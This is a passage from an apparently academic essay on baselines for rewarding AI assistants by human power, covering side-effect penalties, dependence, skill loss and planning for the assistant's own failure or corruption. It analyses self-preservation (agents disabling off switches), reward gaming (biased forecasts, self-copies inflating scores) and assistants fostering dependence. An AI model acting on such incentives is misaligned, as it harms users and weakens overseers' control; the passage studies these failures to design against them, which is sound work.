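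In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online practice to in-person contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea that people qualify for these contests if they use AI to support their practice, but not if they use it instead of practising. The study covers a much longer period than any experiment, but the programmers chose how to use AI, and the most able may have used it more wisely.

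The experiments are short, and most of them test people almost at once.

| Study | Time with the AI | When the unaided test took place |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, fractions and reading | Part of a session of about 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Wu and colleagues, logic puzzles | 20 minutes | In the same session |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Up to 35 minutes | In the same session |
| Contractor and Reyes, unfamiliar subjects | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and about a week later |
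| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Up to three months of routine use | During the same three months |

A deficit just after the AI is removed might fade after an afternoon of working alone, or it might grow over years of daily AI use. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that existing studies don't establish that people's abilities stay lower after assistance ends. So far, there is good evidence that people often learn less when an AI does the work for them, some evidence that they give up sooner, and little firm evidence that they lose skills they had already mastered.

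Nobody trained these assistants to increase a person's power. Most were general-purpose chatbots, the puzzle helper followed a fixed rule, and the hospital software marked growths on a screen. The experiments are therefore evidence about the claim that people who rely on an assistant may lose skills, one premise of the argument against rewarding total power. They can't show which kind of help an assistant rewarded for total power would choose.

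The assistant's choice would depend on which kind of help achieves more while it is present, and the experimental results conflict. In the Turkish schools, hints raised practice scores more than direct answers did, so an assistant rewarded only for those scores would have done better to give hints. But GPT Base's answers were wrong about half the time, and an accurate chatbot could have given every student a perfect practice score. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who used AI mainly for explanations handed in essays hardly better than the comparison group's. The roughly six students who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations higher, but when those students wrote on their own a week later, they had no advantage left.

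## Measuring a person's power without the assistant

Some of the experiments on lost assistance compared people's unaided work before and after they used an AI. Others compared users with people who had never had it. The two methods remove the assistant in different ways and can give different answers about the same person. A designer who wants to reward more than total power has to choose which imagined situation without the assistant to use as the baseline.

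Suppose the person who could write in two languages has used the assistant for a year and forgotten one of them. The assistant still writes in eight languages, so total power is 3 bits. The best rival product writes in four, including the one the person remembers, but their employer would need a year to approve it. An earlier version of the assistant wrote in six.

| Baseline | Power in the baseline | Gap from 3 bits | What the gap measures |
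|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is switched off now | 0 bits | 3 bits | What the person would lose at once |
| The assistant was never deployed | 1 bit | 2 bits | Everything the assistant has changed for the person |
| The assistant is idle for one step, then resumes | 2.97 bits | 0.03 bits | What one action adds |
| The rival is already installed in its place | 2 bits | 1 bit | The assistant's advantage over the best alternative |
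| The earlier version is in its place | 2.58 bits | 0.42 bits | What the latest improvements add |

The third row assumes that a letter loses 1% of its value for each day of delay, and that one step is a day. At that rate, help a year away adds almost nothing to unaided power, so the first row shows 0 bits despite the rival.

Much of the thinking about baselines comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes while doing a task. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases. A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

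reward = task reward − λ × distance between the actual situation and the baseline

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the measure of distance and the scale λ as three separate design decisions. The penalties in this research usually concern what the AI system could still do, rather than what a person could do. The same baselines can still be used to measure human power, but they bring many of the same faults.

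### Switched off now or never deployed

The switched-off baseline measures how much power a person has without the assistant. It is one of the easiest of the five baselines to check, because someone can switch the assistant off and see what happens.

The result depends on when the assistant stops working. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be disastrous for a system in continuous control, such as one driving a car on a highway. If the assistant stopped working while the car was at full speed, the passenger might lose everything, even if they could have driven home after a proper handover. The designer can specify that the assistant first brings the car to a safe stop, but Lindner and colleagues regard designing safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem.

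Measuring a person's power with the assistant switched off also takes their current abilities as given. Someone who has forgotten a language has lost it whether the assistant is on or off, so this baseline can't show whether the assistant caused the loss.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) defines the never-deployed baseline using a signal that turns the AI on and has a small chance of failing. The baseline is the world we would expect if the signal failed. Because this is a conditional probability, the definition works even when failure is extremely unlikely.

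However, the reason for the failure can distort the comparison. If the most likely cause is a power cut, the baseline also includes the other effects of a power cut, such as the person's dictionary app not working. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* notes that a causal comparison may be better than a conditional one when we want to know what the AI caused.

A world where the assistant was never deployed also differs from one where it is deployed but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues observe that an AI system can affect its surroundings just by being there. A person might drop their Turkish course on hearing about the assistant, before it has written any letters. The course is already dropped in the idle baseline, so dropping it counts as an effect of the assistant only when the comparison is with the never-deployed baseline.

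The main weakness of the never-deployed baseline is that nobody can observe it. Researchers can estimate an average from a comparison group, but they can only forecast what a particular person would have learned or forgotten without the assistant, and that forecast becomes less reliable every year.

### Separating mediated power from the lasting effect

Three of these quantities fit into one equation. Let T be total power, U unaided power now, and N the person's power if the assistant had never existed. Then:

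T − N = (T − U) + (U − N)

The left side is the assistant's net effect. The first bracket is mediated power and the second is the lasting effect. In the example, T is 3 bits, U is 0 and N is 1, so 2 = 3 + (−1).

The equation is true for any three numbers because U cancels out. It is useful because the same net effect can describe very different situations. Here are four people who all started with two languages and would still know exactly two if the assistant had never existed:

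| After a year with the assistant, the person | Net effect | Mediated power | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten one language | 2 bits | 3 bits | −1 bit |
| Still knows two languages | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Has learned two more | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Has learned all eight | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A study that only compared people using the assistant with people who had never had it would find the same benefit in all four cases. Testing the users with the assistant switched off would distinguish the four cases.

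A total can also stay the same when a person loses one ability and gains another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give this as a reason not to penalise falls in empowerment alone. If an agent destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place, the number of reachable outcomes may stay the same, so the penalty would not count the loss of the sushi.

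Non-obstruction, a criterion from work on corrigibility, avoids this by comparing goals one at a time. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves the person at least as able to achieve each goal as they would have been if it had stayed off. Suppose the person forgot Welsh, one of their two languages, and the assistant doesn't know it. The assistant has raised the number of possible letters from two to eight, but it has obstructed the goal of writing in Welsh.

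Choosing the set of goals takes some care, because running any AI obstructs the goal that no AI should ever run. The baseline can also be too low, since even a harmful AI passes the test if something else would have ruined the person's prospects anyway.

Non-obstruction counts what the person can get from the AI. In the original example, the assistant passes because it can write in the language the person has forgotten, even though the person now depends on it. To detect this dependence, the designer would have to compare, for each goal, what the person can do unaided with what they could have done if the AI had never been deployed. The assistant would fail that test because the person can no longer write in the language alone.

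### Comparing one action with doing nothing

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that resets at every step. It compares the result of the agent's next action with the result of doing nothing instead. This avoids two kinds of bad behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in small simulated worlds.

In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner. An agent penalised for distance from the starting situation took the sushi off the belt, under some measures of distance, to stop the diner from eating it. An assistant whose baseline was the person's abilities on the first day might similarly interfere if the person deliberately gave up a language to make time for the piano.

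In the other world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several penalties based on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so letting it break brought the world closer to that outcome. An assistant penalised for any departure from the never-deployed baseline could likewise teach somebody Turkish, collect a reward for teaching, and then let them forget it. Penalising only losses removes this problem.

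The one-step baseline avoided both behaviours in the simulations, but it can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch. Disabling the switch now gains the agent one step of operation compared with waiting a step and then disabling it. With the discount they used in their experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250.

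Their solution is to let both situations run forward for several steps with the agent doing nothing, and compare the results. This would detect the damage from a falling vase that takes a few seconds to hit the ground, but it would work less well for skills. In each comparison, the assistant writes one more letter and then stops, so the person takes up writing again and loses little practice. In reality the assistant keeps writing, and after 300 letters the person may have lost the language, though no single comparison showed much harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the forecast could instead follow the system's actual plan, which would reveal the loss.

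Even when the forecast is accurate, a penalty can leave an agent with no reason to undo what it has done. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The agent is penalized for what the open door will lead to, but once the door is open, leaving it open is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Similarly, an assistant that took over someone's letters during a busy month would be penalized once for the predicted loss of skill, and would then have no reason to hand the work back.

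*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning instead of restarting it at every step. That seems right for skills too, because people usually lose them gradually.

### Putting another AI in the assistant's place

The best-alternative baseline assumes that a replacement is already working, so it leaves out the cost and delay of switching. In the example, the person would lose 3 bits if the assistant stopped now, but only 1 bit if the rival were already installed. The 2-bit difference comes from the employer's slow approval, and a standing contract with the rival would eliminate it without changing either product.

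This baseline measures how hard one assistant is to replace, but it can miss dependence on AI in general. If the rival were equally good and instantly available, the person would lose nothing when either assistant was removed, but would lose all the power beyond their own skill when both were. For someone who still knows two languages, that loss is 2 bits. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each assistant's contribution over every order in which they could arrive and gives each of them 1 bit. This divides the credit fairly but would be a poor forecast of an outage, because the person would lose either nothing or 2 bits.

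A weaker AI is a useful baseline when doing nothing is unrealistic. If doing nothing would crash a car, spilling coffee in it adds no damage relative to that baseline, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline that at least follows the road. In the comments on Krakovna's post, TurnTrout proposes training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. Comparing the more capable system with that policy then shows what it adds to ordinary help.

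It is hard to decide how weak the weaker AI should be, and the designer can get almost any answer by changing the comparison. The assistant adds 0.42 bits compared with a version that writes in six languages, but 2 bits compared with one that writes in only two, including the one the person still knows.

Another proposal would measure how well people perform after an AI advises them, and compare this with two baselines. In the first, the person gets no advice. In the second, a weak AI model gets the advice and completes the task. The second comparison helps to show how much of the work the person did. If the advice is a finished Turkish letter, the weak model can copy it as well as the person can, so the person has added nothing. If the advice is a comment on tone that only a Turkish speaker could use, the person does better than the model.

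An assistant rewarded for this difference would have a reason to give advice that people can understand and build on. But it would get no reward for clear advice that the weak model could also follow, and it might get more by phrasing its advice in a code that only the user knew.

### What each quantity rewards

The next table starts with a person who knows two languages and has the assistant. It shows how four events would change the quantities a designer might reward.

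| Event | Total power | Mediated power | Unaided power | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person forgets one language | 0 | +1 bit | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| The person learns two of the assistant's languages | 0 | −1 bit | +1 bit | +1 bit |
| The assistant learns eight more languages | +1 bit | +1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant stops writing letters | −2 bits | −2 bits | 0 | 0 |

Total power does not reflect how much the person depends on the assistant. Mediated power is a much worse reward than total power, because it rises when the person loses a skill and falls when they learn one. An assistant that maximised it would have a reason to discourage practice and drive away other helpers. Mediated power is still a useful measurement when planning for outages.

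Measuring only a person's unaided power rewards an assistant for teaching but not for useful service. An assistant that wrote all of a person's letters would score the same as one that wrote none, provided the person's skills and other resources were the same. An assistant might score higher by refusing to help, if refusal made the person practise.

Unaided power also has a loophole, because the baseline removes only this assistant and keeps other tools. An assistant could install a copy of itself on the person's computer, and the copy would count as another tool. Unaided power would then rise to 3 bits, even if the same company could switch off both the assistant and its copy. Bales remarks that it's unclear how to count AI systems, and this measure depends on the answer. A sensible rule would remove everything likely to fail along with the assistant, including copies, other products on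 the same servers, and anything the same company can withdraw.

A reward for the lasting effect gives the same incentives as a reward for unaided power. The two differ only by N, the power the person would have had if the assistant had never been deployed, and nothing the assistant does can change that. If one action leads to 1 bit of unaided power and another to 2, the second is better by 1 bit whether or not we subtract N. By the same reasoning, rewarding the net effect is equivalent to rewarding total power, so a designer can't prevent dependence just by subtracting the never-deployed baseline.

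Mediated power behaves differently because the assistant can lower the quantity being subtracted. A reward for outperforming the best alternative has the same fault, since it rises when the alternative gets worse. So does a reward for improving on one idle step, which would favour keeping a person in situations like the car on the highway, where every second of steering averts a disaster.

Rewarding an assistant for a person's unaided power also gives it less reason to avoid shutdown. In one of the simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable its own off switch. Some versions of the agent that were penalised only for losing abilities, relative to doing nothing, disabled it. As Turner and colleagues explain, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do, so a penalty on decreases doesn't deter it. A person's unaided power is measured as if the assistant were already gone,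 so being switched off doesn't lower the assistant's reward, except by preventing lessons or other lasting help it could still have given.

### A price or a floor

An obvious compromise is to reward total power and penalise mediated power. With a weight w between 0 and 1:

T − w(T − U) = (1 − w)T + wU

This is the same weighted sum of total and unaided power that gave the assistant a reason to teach. If unaided power has weight w, the assistant will let the person lose 1 bit of it when the person's total power rises by more than w/(1 − w) bits. This threshold is 1 bit at w = 0.5 and 9 bits at w = 0.9.

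Nine bits may not be strong protection, because a very capable assistant might be able to multiply the number of outcomes by 512. In this example, the person's unaided power can't fall below zero but total power can keep growing, so any fixed weight below 1 may become too small as the assistant improves.

Some compromises are out of reach at any weight. Suppose the assistant has to choose one of three ways of working, with these long-run averages:

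| Way of working | Total power | Unaided power |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every letter | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Writes some letters and coaches the person on others | 2.4 bits | 1 bit |
| Only teaches | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The weighted sum is highest when the assistant writes every letter if w is below 1/3, and when it only coaches if w is above 1/3. No weight makes a mixture of writing and coaching the best choice. If coaching took less time and the mixture gave 2.9 bits of total power, the mixture would be best for any weight between about 0.09 and 0.47.

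Lindner and colleagues describe a related difficulty with λ in side-effect penalties. Designers often start with a high value and reduce it until the system does something useful. But the range of good values can be so narrow that they skip it, and the system goes straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

A floor on unaided power handles the three ways of working better than a penalty does. The designer tells the assistant to maximise total power while keeping unaided power at or above 1 bit. The assistant then chooses the mixture, which gives more total power than the other option that meets the floor. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be read as implying a constraint, but in this example no weight produces the same choice as the floor.

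Heitzig and Potham mention similar floors, under which an AI system could pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. They warn that this condition may be impossible to satisfy. But their measure of power includes what people can do with the AI's help, so someone who has forgotten every language but has a good assistant would meet the condition. Protecting skills therefore requires a separate floor for unaided power.

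Setting that floor requires another choice of baseline. A floor at the person's starting level is easy to check, but it makes the assistant responsible for declines caused by illness and old age, and it may be impossible to meet. A floor at N falls when the person would have lost the ability anyway, but someone has to estimate N. Neither floor gives the assistant a reason to teach anything once the person is above it. Giving unaided power a small weight could provide that reason, and the floor would limit how much of that power the assistant may trade away.

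The designer could also set a separate floor for each ability, for example by adapting a 2020 method from Krakovna and colleagues. Their agent gets full credit for a possible future task if it could do the task at least as well as it could have by default, and no extra credit for doing better. The same rule for people's unaided abilities would prevent an assistant from offsetting a person's loss of one language by teaching them another. It would also give no credit for new skills, and it would count a loss even when someone happily exchanged one skill for another. Separate floors therefore make most sense for a short list of abilities that the person, or a regulator, has decided to protect.

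### Wheelchairs and prostheses

Suppose someone can reach eight places with a powered wheelchair but only one without it. Their total power is 3 bits, their unaided power is 0, and the chair mediates all 3 bits. The person who forgot a language also has 3 bits of mediated power, so a penalty on mediated power would be the same for both.

The two cases differ in their lasting effect. If the wheelchair had never existed, this person could still reach only one place, so N is 0 and the equation is 3 = 3 + 0. For the person who forgot a language, it is 2 = 3 + (−1). A floor at N allows the wheelchair, while a fixed floor of 1 bit would require more power than the person can have without the wheelchair.

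High mediated power still matters for a wheelchair user, because it shows how much they need a spare battery, quick repairs and secure control of the chair. Pettit's question about who could take the help away also applies, but none of this is a reason to use the chair less.

When an AI controls a person's prosthetic arm, the person's measured unaided power depends on whether the baseline removes only the AI or the whole arm. Switching off the AI may leave the arm limp or return it to a simple manual mode. A manual mode raises unaided power without reducing what the arm can do when the AI is working, so a designer who rewards unaided power has a reason to include one. Removing the whole arm would measure dependence on the prosthesis, which the person may not want or be able to reduce.

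### Skills that have become obsolete

People often let a skill go because a tool has made it unnecessary. The definition of unaided power already handles some of these cases, because it leaves other tools in place. A person who forgets long division but owns a calculator can still divide without the AI assistant, so their unaided power is unchanged, at least if the goal is to get the answer. Unaided power falls if the assistant is the only thing that replaced the skill.

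Other skills become obsolete because the goal disappears. Knowing how to send a telegram, for example, is useless after the telegraph office closes. If the office would have stayed open without the assistant, the telegram counts as a lost outcome under the never-deployed baseline. Whether that loss matters depends on whether people would still have a use for telegrams. A list of goals based only on what is possible today would leave telegrams out.

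People can also use the time they save for something else. If someone gives up a language and learns an equally wide range of piano pieces, a total across goals may show no loss, while comparing the goals separately shows that the language is gone. The total is more sensible when the person chose the exchange, but the separate comparison is more useful when the assistant steered them into it or they never noticed it. Neither calculation records who made the choice, so the assistant would have to ask the person which abilities they want to keep.

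### An assistant that everyone uses

When many people use an assistant, it matters whether the baseline removes it from one person's life or from everyone's. In the earlier example, a neighbour wrote letters in two other languages but stopped because everybody else got an assistant. The person still has their own two languages.

| Baseline for the past | N | Net effect | Mediated power | Lasting effect |
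|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person never used the assistant, but others did | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The assistant never existed | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 bit |

The first baseline shows no lasting harm, because the neighbour would have stopped helping no matter what this one person did. Every user could get the same result, even though together they caused the neighbour to stop. The second baseline includes this loss, so it is better for judging what an assistant has done to a community, while the first is better for advising one person on whether to use it.

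The same distinction applies to switching the assistant off today. If only this person loses access, a colleague can ask the assistant for the letter, so the person seems to depend on it very little. If the service fails for everyone, the colleague can't help either, and the person's unaided power falls from nearly 3 bits to 1. A designer preparing for outages should calculate both figures, since the people someone turns to for help may rely on the same system.

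Comparisons are hardest to make for humanity as a whole. Bales describes one form of human disempowerment as the loss of whatever influence over civilisation humanity "would otherwise have". Measuring that loss also requires a baseline, but there is no comparison group for all of humanity.

### When the assistant's forecasts set the baseline

The never-deployed baseline is a forecast of how much power the person would have if the assistant had never been deployed, and the assistant may be the system best able to make that forecast. It could then change N, or at least the estimate of N used to calculate its score.

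The person who forgot a language has 0 bits of unaided power and would have had 1 bit if the assistant had never existed. Subtracting N is no longer harmless if the assistant forecasts that they would have forgotten the language anyway, because estimated N then falls to 0 and the lasting effect appears to be 0 instead of −1. A floor set at N also falls to 0, so the assistant meets its requirement without preserving anything.

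This could happen without deliberate deception. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce world models that are convenient but inaccurate, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. An assistant that learned from its score could gradually become more pessimistic about how people would do without it, because pessimistic forecasts raise its score.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If the assistant tells someone they would never learn Turkish alone, they may stop trying, and their later failure will seem to confirm the forecast. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions. Heitzig and Potham say that AI systems that make decisions using world models can't always avoid them, and suggest asking the model counterfactual questions as a possible remedy.

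Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, develops a related approach. The designers build a world model that deliberately differs from the real world. The system works out the best action in that model, then carries it out in the real world. Holtman uses this method to weaken an agent's incentive to manipulate the people improving its reward function, and to construct a counterfactual oracle. The oracle is a question-answering system designed to choose its answers as if nobody would read them, so that it gains nothing from their effect on readers.

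An oracle of this kind could estimate what a person would have learned without the assistant, and it would have no incentive to discourage them. But its estimate might still be wrong, and nobody could check it for that particular person. A simpler safeguard is to have someone else make the forecast before the assistant is deployed, then keep it fixed. The assistant can't influence a fixed forecast, but the forecast will gradually go out of date as the person changes jobs, falls ill or develops new interests. Updating it from a comparison group of people without the assistant would help, as long as the assistant can't influence who is in the group or how people interpret the results.

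## Making the assistant plan for its own absence

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and change what the assistant expects to happen. If the assistant plans as though it may stop working, the person's unaided power becomes part of the future it is trying to improve. Heitzig and Potham propose this in Appendix D of their 2026 paper, along with a version in which the assistant plans as though it may turn against the people it serves.

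### A chance of stopping

The designer extends the assistant's ordinary model of the world by adding a chance δ that the assistant fails at each step. The failure may be temporary or permanent, and while it lasts the assistant "passes", or does nothing. The assistant then calculates power and chooses actions as before, but with the extended model. Plans that leave people helpless without the assistant score worse, because the extended model includes futures in which it has failed.

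When the assistant could never fail, it had no reason to spend a year teaching the person two languages it could already write. Now suppose that each day it has an independent chance d of being out of service, that letters can't wait, and that the person can still finish the course within the year.

| | Power on days with the assistant | Power on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 3 bits | 1 bit |
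| During the year of lessons | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| After the lessons | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The lessons cost 1 bit on days when the assistant is working, or 1 − d bits on average. In each later year they add 1 bit on days when it is absent, or d bits on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later years have a combined weight of 9, so teaching pays when

9d > 1 − d

which means when d is above 0.1.

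The threshold is lower if the assistant values each day at −2^(−bits), as Heitzig and Potham's objective does with the setting used earlier. The loss becomes (1 − d)/8 and the later gain 9d/4, so teaching is worthwhile when d is above 1/19, or about 0.053. This way of valuing power made the assistant less willing to teach when there were no failures, but it makes the assistant more willing when failures can occur, because the new languages help on the days when the person has least power. These calculations are illustrative, and real lessons would have other drawbacks and benefits.

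The condition in Appendix D is that δ should exceed 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the assistant's discount factor, but the appendix doesn't include a derivation. In the example, 1 − γ_r is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is exactly the threshold for expected bits. The two match for any discount factor if a lesson takes away as many bits per day as it later adds. If it takes away twice as many, d has to exceed 0.18, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the assistant will teach.

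For an assistant that maximises expected bits, planning for its absence is the same as weighting unaided power by d and total power by 1 − d. In the earlier comparison of three ways of working, no such weighting could make the assistant combine writing letters with coaching. If each day is instead valued at −2^(−bits), that combination is the best choice when d is between about 0.11 and 0.19.

### A chance of turning against people

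The other version adds a label to every state of the world that records whether the assistant is corrupted. At each step, a healthy assistant has a chance δ′ of becoming corrupted permanently. The calculation then changes signs in two places:

1. In a corrupted state, it multiplies the present level of human power by −1. The best action by this reversed score is the one that minimises human power, so the model predicts that the corrupted assistant will take it.
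2. Where a healthy state leads to a corrupted one, it multiplies the long-term score, L, by −1. This is meant to turn the corrupted assistant's success back into a loss from the healthy assistant's point of view.

The method requires setting ρ, the parameter for aversion to uncertainty, to 1, because otherwise the assistant cannot calculate L for a state from the values of L for the states that may follow it.

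However, taken literally, the second sign change gives the wrong answer because L is the logarithm of a sum over time. Suppose a healthy assistant would give the person 3 bits forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is 3 − log2 10, or about −0.3. A corrupted assistant that held the person at 1 bit forever would have a reversed score of −(1 + log2 10), or about −4.3, which becomes +4.3 after the sign change. The healthy assistant would therefore prefer to become corrupted.

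Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version avoids this error because it changes the sign of an ordinary discounted sum, so the two changes cancel. The 2026 version can also avoid it by reversing the terms it adds up, −2^(−power) and −2^(−L), instead of power and L.

With that correction, planning for corruption can discourage the assistant from acquiring dangerous access. Access to the person's email account adds 1 bit while the assistant works properly, but a corrupted assistant could use it to block every letter, taking the person from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that expects only to be absent would still accept the access. An assistant that values each year at −2^(−bits) and puts the chance of permanent corruption above about 1.4% per year would decline it.

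The paper's conclusion mentions a third kind of failure, in which the assistant acts at random. For letters this is about as bad as absence, since an assistant that wrote in a random language would leave the person with 1.07 bits, compared with 1 bit if it wrote nothing. But random steering by an assistant that drives a car could be far worse than a safe stop, so designers need to model the failures their particular system could have.

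### Short outages and permanent loss

Appendix D allows both temporary and permanent failures but gives one condition for the rate. The length of a failure matters a great deal, because people can often wait out a short one. If a letter loses 1% of its value for each day of delay, knowing two more languages adds this much power at the start of an outage:

| Length of the outage | Power added by the two languages |
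|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.007 bits |
| 30 days | 0.23 bits |
| 100 days | 0.69 bits |
| Permanent | 1 bit |

Frequent one-day outages would therefore give the assistant very little reason to teach, unless the letters were urgent.

Even a small annual chance of losing the assistant permanently has a much larger effect, because the loss leaves the person without help in every later year. If the assistant is sure to last through the year of lessons, teaching is worthwhile when the chance of permanent failure is above about 1.2% per year. With the valuation that protects people who have little power, the threshold is about 0.6%. The rate in Appendix D, above 10% in this example, is much higher than the rate needed to make teaching worthwhile if the failure is permanent.

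### Who sets the rate

The designer chooses δ, and the method doesn't require it to match how often the assistant fails. A company has records of its outages, but it may want customers to keep using its product, which would give it a reason to set δ low. A regulator or an independent evaluator could set a minimum.

An invented failure rate affects every plan that depends on the assistant's future. An upgrade that would add 1 bit in each later year is worth 9 bits to an assistant that expects to keep working, but only about 4.3 bits to one that expects a 10% annual chance of permanent failure. If the upgrade meant losing 5 bits of service, the second assistant would refuse it, even if its actual chance of failing were close to zero.

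The person may also have to sit through lessons they are unlikely to need. If an assistant plans for absence on 11% of days but is absent on only 0.1%, it will impose a loss of 1 bit for an expected gain of 0.009 bits. The designer could still justify this as a way to protect independence, but would have to defend the 11% rate as a penalty on dependence rather than as a forecast. The assistant also should not base its advice on the invented rate, because it might then tell people to buy a backup for a danger that exists only in its planning model.

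### Predicting how people would manage

To plan for its absence, the assistant has to predict what people would do without it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their own results apply to real people only as far as the model of human behaviour is accurate. Here an error could easily favour the assistant by making it too optimistic about people, whereas the danger with the never-deployed baseline was pessimism. For example, if the assistant wrongly expects people to relearn a lost language within a month, its absence seems nearly harmless and its score goes up.

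The forecast has to include effort as well as knowledge, since people in Liu's experiments gave up more often after losing the AI. It also has to include forgetting, because the assistant writes most of the letters while it is working and a newly taught language may get little use. If the benefit of the lessons shrinks by a fifth each year, the threshold for teaching rises from 0.1 to about 0.24 on expected bits.

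Rates of forgetting differ greatly between skills. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a person's capability as growing with practice and decaying when they delegate. They fitted the decay rate separately to studies in several fields. Their figures imply that a doctor who delegated everything would lose half their ability to detect growths during colonoscopy in about 35 weeks, while a pilot who did the same would take about 29 years to lose half their situational awareness. Each rate comes from a single observed decline, so these numbers are very uncertain, but an assistant that borrowed a rate from the wrong field could still be wrong by a large factor.

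Their model also predicts that people who have lost nearly all of a skill will barely recover it after the AI is removed, whereas the simpler models they compare it with predict that the skill will gradually return. Which model an assistant uses could determine whether it treats its own failure as a temporary inconvenience or a lasting loss.

People may also respond differently from one another. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) combines unreliable AI with skills that change through use. When people's ability to use AI also changes, the model can produce distinct groups with high and low skill. A forecast for the average person might then describe hardly anyone. Huang and Vishnoi find that small initial differences can lead to very different levels of skill, which also makes it difficult to predict how one individual will respond.

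### What pilots practise

Aviation has long had to prepare people for the failure of a reliable machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to train pilots in manually flown departures, arrivals and slow flight. Since 2013 it has also encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Simulators let pilots practise for rare failures without putting passengers at risk.

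Research on pilots suggests that practice has to match what they would do if the automation failed. Automation weakens their awareness of the situation more than their physical flying skills. In studies that Park and colleagues cite, 38–44% of pilots who flew by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight failed basic tests of this awareness in simulators. These findings don't measure the effect of rules on manual flying, but they suggest that a few minutes at the controls are not enough to maintain the ability to understand what is happening.

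Park and colleagues also simulated compulsory practice. When people did 20% of their tasks without AI, they kept 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation, in which the AI already failed 5% of the time. Periodic AI failures raised capability 2.7-fold. The direction of these results isn't surprising, because the model is built on the assumption that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it, and their size depends on uncertain rates. The simulated people gained because the AI was actually unavailable. An assistant that only plans for failure has to turn that plan into lessons or practice before anyone benefits.

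Practice that maintains a skill the person already has can reduce their power much less than the year of lessons does. Suppose the assistant lets the person write the letters in their own two languages, and each one takes a day longer. The person can still get all eight letters, and total power falls by only about 0.007 bits. If this keeps them from forgetting one of the languages, it produces a net gain in power in the long run when the assistant is absent on more than about 0.7% of days. Planning for a realistic failure rate might therefore be enough to make the assistant preserve existing skills, even if only an inflated rate would make it teach new ones. As with the pilots, the practice would have to cover everything the person would need to do alone, such as checking facts and noticing that a letter is due.

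### Whether the assistant would still protect itself

Planning for failure weakens the assistant's incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't remove it. In the running example, if the assistant is destroyed, the person loses 2 bits in every later year, or 18 bits in total after discounting. If the assistant already expects a 10% annual chance of permanent failure, the loss falls to about 8.5 bits. If it has also taught the person two languages, the loss is about 4.3 bits. Under the earlier calculation, teaching also raises the person's unaided power enough for the assistant to leave the pause button enabled.

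The designer should make the invented failure impossible to prevent, or the assistant might use resources to protect itself from an imaginary danger. The failure should also disable any copies of the assistant, for the same reason that the measure of unaided power should exclude them.

An assistant that plans for its own possible corruption has a better reason to accept a destroy button. Suppose a corrupted assistant would reduce the person to 0 bits, and people would destroy it promptly if it turned against them. A healthy assistant that values each year at −2^(−bits) does better by leaving the button enabled if corruption is more than about three-quarters as likely as somebody destroying it by mistake. This works only if a corrupted assistant can't disable the button first, so a healthy one also has a reason to make the button tamper-proof.

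### No test so far

Heitzig and Potham haven't tested either version in an experiment. Their 2025 paper lists both as possible extensions and says that planning for failure "will prevent" too much dependence. The 2026 paper says it "should prevent" this and leaves testing the whole approach to a companion paper.

The 2025 paper reports an experiment with the basic objective, in which a simulated robot had to help a person past a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The model included no chance that the robot would fail. Unlocking the door also helped the person while the robot was working and afterwards, so the robot never had to choose between helping the person now and making them independent in the long term.

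Steyvers tested a related idea in simulation. Decisions were correct 91% of the time when the adviser sometimes stayed silent, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% when it never did. The selective adviser planned for people losing interest in its help, not for its own failure.

A direct test could use a door that closes when the robot lets go, unless the robot has taken the extra time to wedge it open. Researchers could vary the failure rate, see when the robot switches to the wedge, and then remove the robot. Testing whether the method preserves skills would require real people and enough time for them to learn and forget.

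## Measuring dependence on assistants now in use

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, and the companies that run them keep records of what people ask for. These records show what a person and an assistant do together, but rarely what the person could do alone. Better evidence comes from occasions when people suddenly lost access to their assistant.

### What conversations can reveal

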